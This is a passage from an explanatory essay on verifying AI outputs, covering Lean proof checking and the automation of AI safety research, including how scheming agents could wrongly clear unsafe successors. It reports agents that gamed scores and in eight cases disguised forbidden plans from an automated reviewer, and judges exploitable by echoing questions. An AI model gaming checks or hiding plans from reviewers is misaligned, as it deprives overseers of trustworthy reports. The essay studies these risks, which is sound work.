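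But the developer needs x to calculate the score, so training has to use questions whose answers are known. A model that gives sensible probabilities for those questions may still be overconfident about corrosion in a particular town. The manager would have to collect many such forecasts and their outcomes to check whether it is.

### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

For mathematics, a developer can often do without a judge. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a small program called the kernel that checks every step. The process works as follows:

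1. A person or a model writes the claim as a precise statement in Lean.
2. A model writes a proof of that statement, also in Lean.
3. The kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from earlier results.
4. A person confirms that the Lean statement means what it was supposed to mean.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that they found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. Unless it has a bug, Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement, so confident language, length and invented authorities would not have helped. A model trained against the kernel can therefore earn reward only by producing a valid proof.

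A Lean proof can show that a result is correct even when the written explanation inspires little trust. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* complains that one of OpenAI's papers dwells on routine preparation and introduces its key idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. The critic would normally be suspicious of such writing, but the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI's paper is therefore correct but unconvincing, the opposite of a persuasive error. The critic adds that the Lean proof provides no understanding, and OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to interpret.

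The person in the last step has to read the statement carefully. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. If a definition accidentally excludes every case, a theorem about those cases is trivially true. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that such a mistake produces no error message, only "a theorem that is true and off target".

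A person can usually check a formal statement much faster than its proof, since the statement may take a page and the proof hundreds, but someone still has to check the statement. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, 42 percent of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The solutions without Lean proofs had less protection against error, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of them "could have issues".

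Readers also need to know which claims the kernel has checked. In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that a smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere must be an ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the checked theorem establishes one counterexample. The accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

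A proof checker helps the manager less, because no set of axioms describes the pipes under the town. A model could prove in Lean that lead will stay below the limit if the pipes corrode according to certain equations and the water's pH never falls below 7.2. Lean's kernel would catch any error in the proof, but someone would still have to check whether the equations fit the town's pipes and measure the pH on Mill Street in August.

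## Advice on AI safety, where errors may surface too late

If the water utility chose the wrong plan, it will eventually find out from its lead readings and can then change the treatment. When developers ask AI systems whether the next AI system is safe, a convincing but wrong answer may leave them no chance to correct the mistake, because the new system could do serious harm before anyone discovers the error.

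Developers may have to ask AI systems for safety advice anyway. If AI systems speed up AI development, risks could emerge faster than human researchers can study them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives this as a reason to automate safety research too. Much of that work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### How honest research could clear an unsafe system

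Bowkis and colleagues, whose distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks came up earlier, wrote their paper about this case. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan that works roughly as follows:

1. Developers build an AI agent that can do research, and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Copies of this agent work with human researchers to study the next, more capable agent.
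3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the next agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the work each time.

The plan depends on a chain of assessments. If ten assessments each have an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one does. An early mistake is especially dangerous because a scheming agent could then sabotage the later assessments.

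However, Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument does not depend on sabotage. There is some evidence for this assumption in current models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Bowkis and colleagues' argument would still apply if every later model passed the same test.

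Nobody can measure the safety of a very capable system directly, because developers can't give it the means to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, examinations of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about behaviour when the stakes are real. This judgement is hard to supervise, and human researchers get it wrong too. Research on making models more capable is easier to check, because a benchmark usually shows quickly whether a change worked.

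Leaving these judgements to people is harder than it sounds. Even if people write the final assessment, the agents that ran the tests will have decided which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did, all of which can affect the result.

Training an agent on reviewers' approval concentrates its errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, of which 10 contain obvious errors and 10 contain subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, and they accept every sound report, so they reject 10 reports and accept 90, of which 10 are wrong. After training, the agent makes no obvious errors, but 12 of its next 100 reports contain subtle ones. Reviewers now reject about one report and accept 99, of which about 11 are wrong.

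The agent has improved, and 88 of its reports are now sound instead of 80. But about 11 percent of accepted reports are wrong, the same as before. A developer who sees rejections fall from ten to one could easily conclude that the research has become far more trustworthy.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer might notice that name, but a model can also pick up much subtler clues. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow. If agents start designing safety measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve on it.

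Finally, an AI system may be deployed before anyone corrects the mistakes in its safety assessment. In most fields, later results reveal earlier mistakes, and the damage is tolerable. In AI safety, the result that reveals a mistake could be the harm that the assessment was supposed to rule out.

This argument shows how the plan could fail but does not estimate how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Small failures of that kind could warn developers that an assessment was too optimistic, but the warnings would be less useful if more capable systems failed in less obvious ways.

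### Ten reports that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even when every report behind it is careful. Suppose ten reports each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each conclusion has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten are wrong only once in ten billion cases. Now suppose the ten reports share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all ten conclusions are wrong if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5 percent, which is 500 million times higher.

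In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the shared assumption is a particular theory of why AI agents behave as they do. For the water utility, it might be a faulty map of the pipes that ten consultants all used before recommending Plan A.

Reading the reports one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each can have the same 10 percent chance of being wrong in both cases. In the second case, about half of that chance comes from the shared assumption and the rest from the report's own faults.

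Adding more reports doesn't solve this. Suppose researchers initially give the next agent a 20 percent chance of scheming, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. Each report is three times as likely to be favourable if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent favourable reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to about 236,000 to 1.

But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, every report comes out favourable whatever the agent is like. A scheming agent would then get ten favourable reports at least 5 percent of the time. The reports can therefore multiply the odds against scheming by no more than 20, to 80 to 1. That leaves at least a 1.2 percent chance that the agent is scheming, however many more reports rely on the same assumption.

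AI research may be especially prone to shared errors, because the agents often have the same weights and training data. Human reviewers also share biases, and whole fields rely on the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model. Others don't show up even when researchers compare the reports in pairs. Suppose three reports are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong ones is always odd. Any two of them look independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be by chance.

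The links can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, the conclusions of papers based on the assumption that it can't may all become invalid at once.

An agent could pick out a few key papers for people to study closely, but people would then have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that show which conclusions depend on which evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help. But such a network contains only the links somebody has thought of.

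### Why debate and decomposition can miss it

Decomposition might give each of the ten reports to a different person. Each person could correctly judge that their report has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The mistake comes when someone combines the ten verdicts as though they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle this step well, because most assume that correct parts are easy to put back together.

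An obfuscated argument contains a false step that is hard to find among many true ones, but here every report may be correct, including its stated uncertainty. A debater would then have no faulty report to find. The debater could instead challenge the claim that the reports are independent, but only if it knows what they share. If both debaters learned from the same data, they may both take the assumption for granted.

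Even if a debater raises the problem, the judge has to decide how likely the ten conclusions are to fail together, which can be as hard as the original question. Prover–estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator has to give the probability that sub-claims are true or false together. But the estimator can't account for a link it has never learned about, and the human verdict in the last round still has to be correct.

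Bowkis and colleagues also suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new outputs, which people could then check thoroughly. The outputs' score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. But if the same mistake appears throughout the original research, outputs that help the agent predict its conclusions will probably contain the mistake too.

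### Is checking research easier than producing it?

Plans to automate safety research usually rely on people being able to recognise good work they could not have produced. Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people can do this for alignment research, as they can for academic papers, which take far less time to review than to write. Christiano argued the same year that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. Both expect people to have some help with the checking, and critics, debate and decomposition are supposed to make it easier still.

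Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI safety, argued in 2022 that people cannot check the plans of a system that understands a field much better than they do, because they can't foresee consequences that the system can. On this view, searching harder for a plan that people approve of makes things worse, because the search finds plans that exploit the gaps in their understanding.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a different objection. When an AI system names a key idea that a paper is missing, a reader can usually check whether it is right, but the reader has no comparable way to check a claim that nothing is missing. This matters a great deal for safety assessments, because "the next system is safe" is a claim that nothing dangerous is missing from the analysis.

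A lot depends on what kind of research the AI systems are doing. In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided alignment research into three kinds:

- Measurable progress means raising a score, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.
- Normal science means testing hypotheses by experiment, as biologists and physicists do.
- Conceptual research covers questions on which neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future.

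Carlsmith divides work by how people can evaluate it, not by the thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because it made predictions that others could test. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, since people have a decent record of judging it and companies have a strong incentive to get it right. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people have a worse record of judging.

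Wentworth doubts that normal science is so easy to separate from conceptual work. He had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thinks one experiment was measuring something else, which the researchers had mistaken for reabsorption. Carlsmith replies that once somebody suggests this, an experiment can probably test it. That seems right, but it doesn't help if nobody makes the suggestion. An honesty test that measures something other than honesty could likewise give the same reassuring result every time.

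They therefore disagree mainly about how much safety research depends on noticing what everyone has overlooked. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a capable and trustworthy AI that does alignment research without major conceptual advances that can be assessed only by argument. If that is wrong, developers would need reliable advice on conceptual questions before they had an AI that could provide it.

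At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Irving, who co-invented debate as a training method and is now chief scientist at Resolution. They took turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence is probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

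Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors on the paper, is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about what people can achieve, but not complacent about existing methods. In a separate online comment, he says that scalable oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect that problem. He hopes for more debate experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to reveal the problem.

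*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution. Someone would then have to judge whether that solution was sound.

### Measurable failures

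Recent evidence supports Carlsmith's optimism about measurable progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five AI agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The misbehaviour included deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in a document. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results.

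To make the scores hard to game, the researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and never showed the agents the test questions. They scored a method on each benchmark by what fraction of the gap to a perfect result it closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

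The leading methods improved results for all ten failures on a further benchmark the agents did not know about. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

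The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and may have the same blind spots as the agents, which were built on the same model.

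One smaller experiment came closer to having an AI system align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its training data, and other failures might not appear in the audit.

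These experiments show that AI agents can reduce a failure once people have found a good way to measure it. Deciding whether the measures capture what matters is still hard to supervise, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their results may not extend to such work.

### Choosing what to study

Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and the only benchmark for this is other researchers' opinions. Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict those opinions. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

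The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat it.

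The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but an agent trained on such a judge's approval could learn to exploit this kind of error by echoing the question instead of proposing better research.

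The human figure of 77 percent calls for as much caution, because it describes unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, where it reached 68 percent. Requiring a two-point gap raised it further. Experts' approval of an ordinary proposal may therefore carry very little information.

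The comparison also gave people an advantage, because they could discuss the proposals and the models could not. In the comments below *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. These results give no sign that the progress on measurable failures has carried over to this task.

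*IdeaTaste* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger sample outside AI safety. It finds that more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing fall well short of the work of human researchers. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI systems rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who relied on presentation would miss most of the difference.

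These ratings don't show which projects would have succeeded. Two researchers can agree because they share a mistaken view of the field, and a model that matched their choices perfectly would be wrong in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. An agent would receive the notes and code from partway through a project and continue the work, and researchers would compare its progress with what people achieved. For those projects, researchers could check the agent's judgement against a known result as well as other people's opinions.
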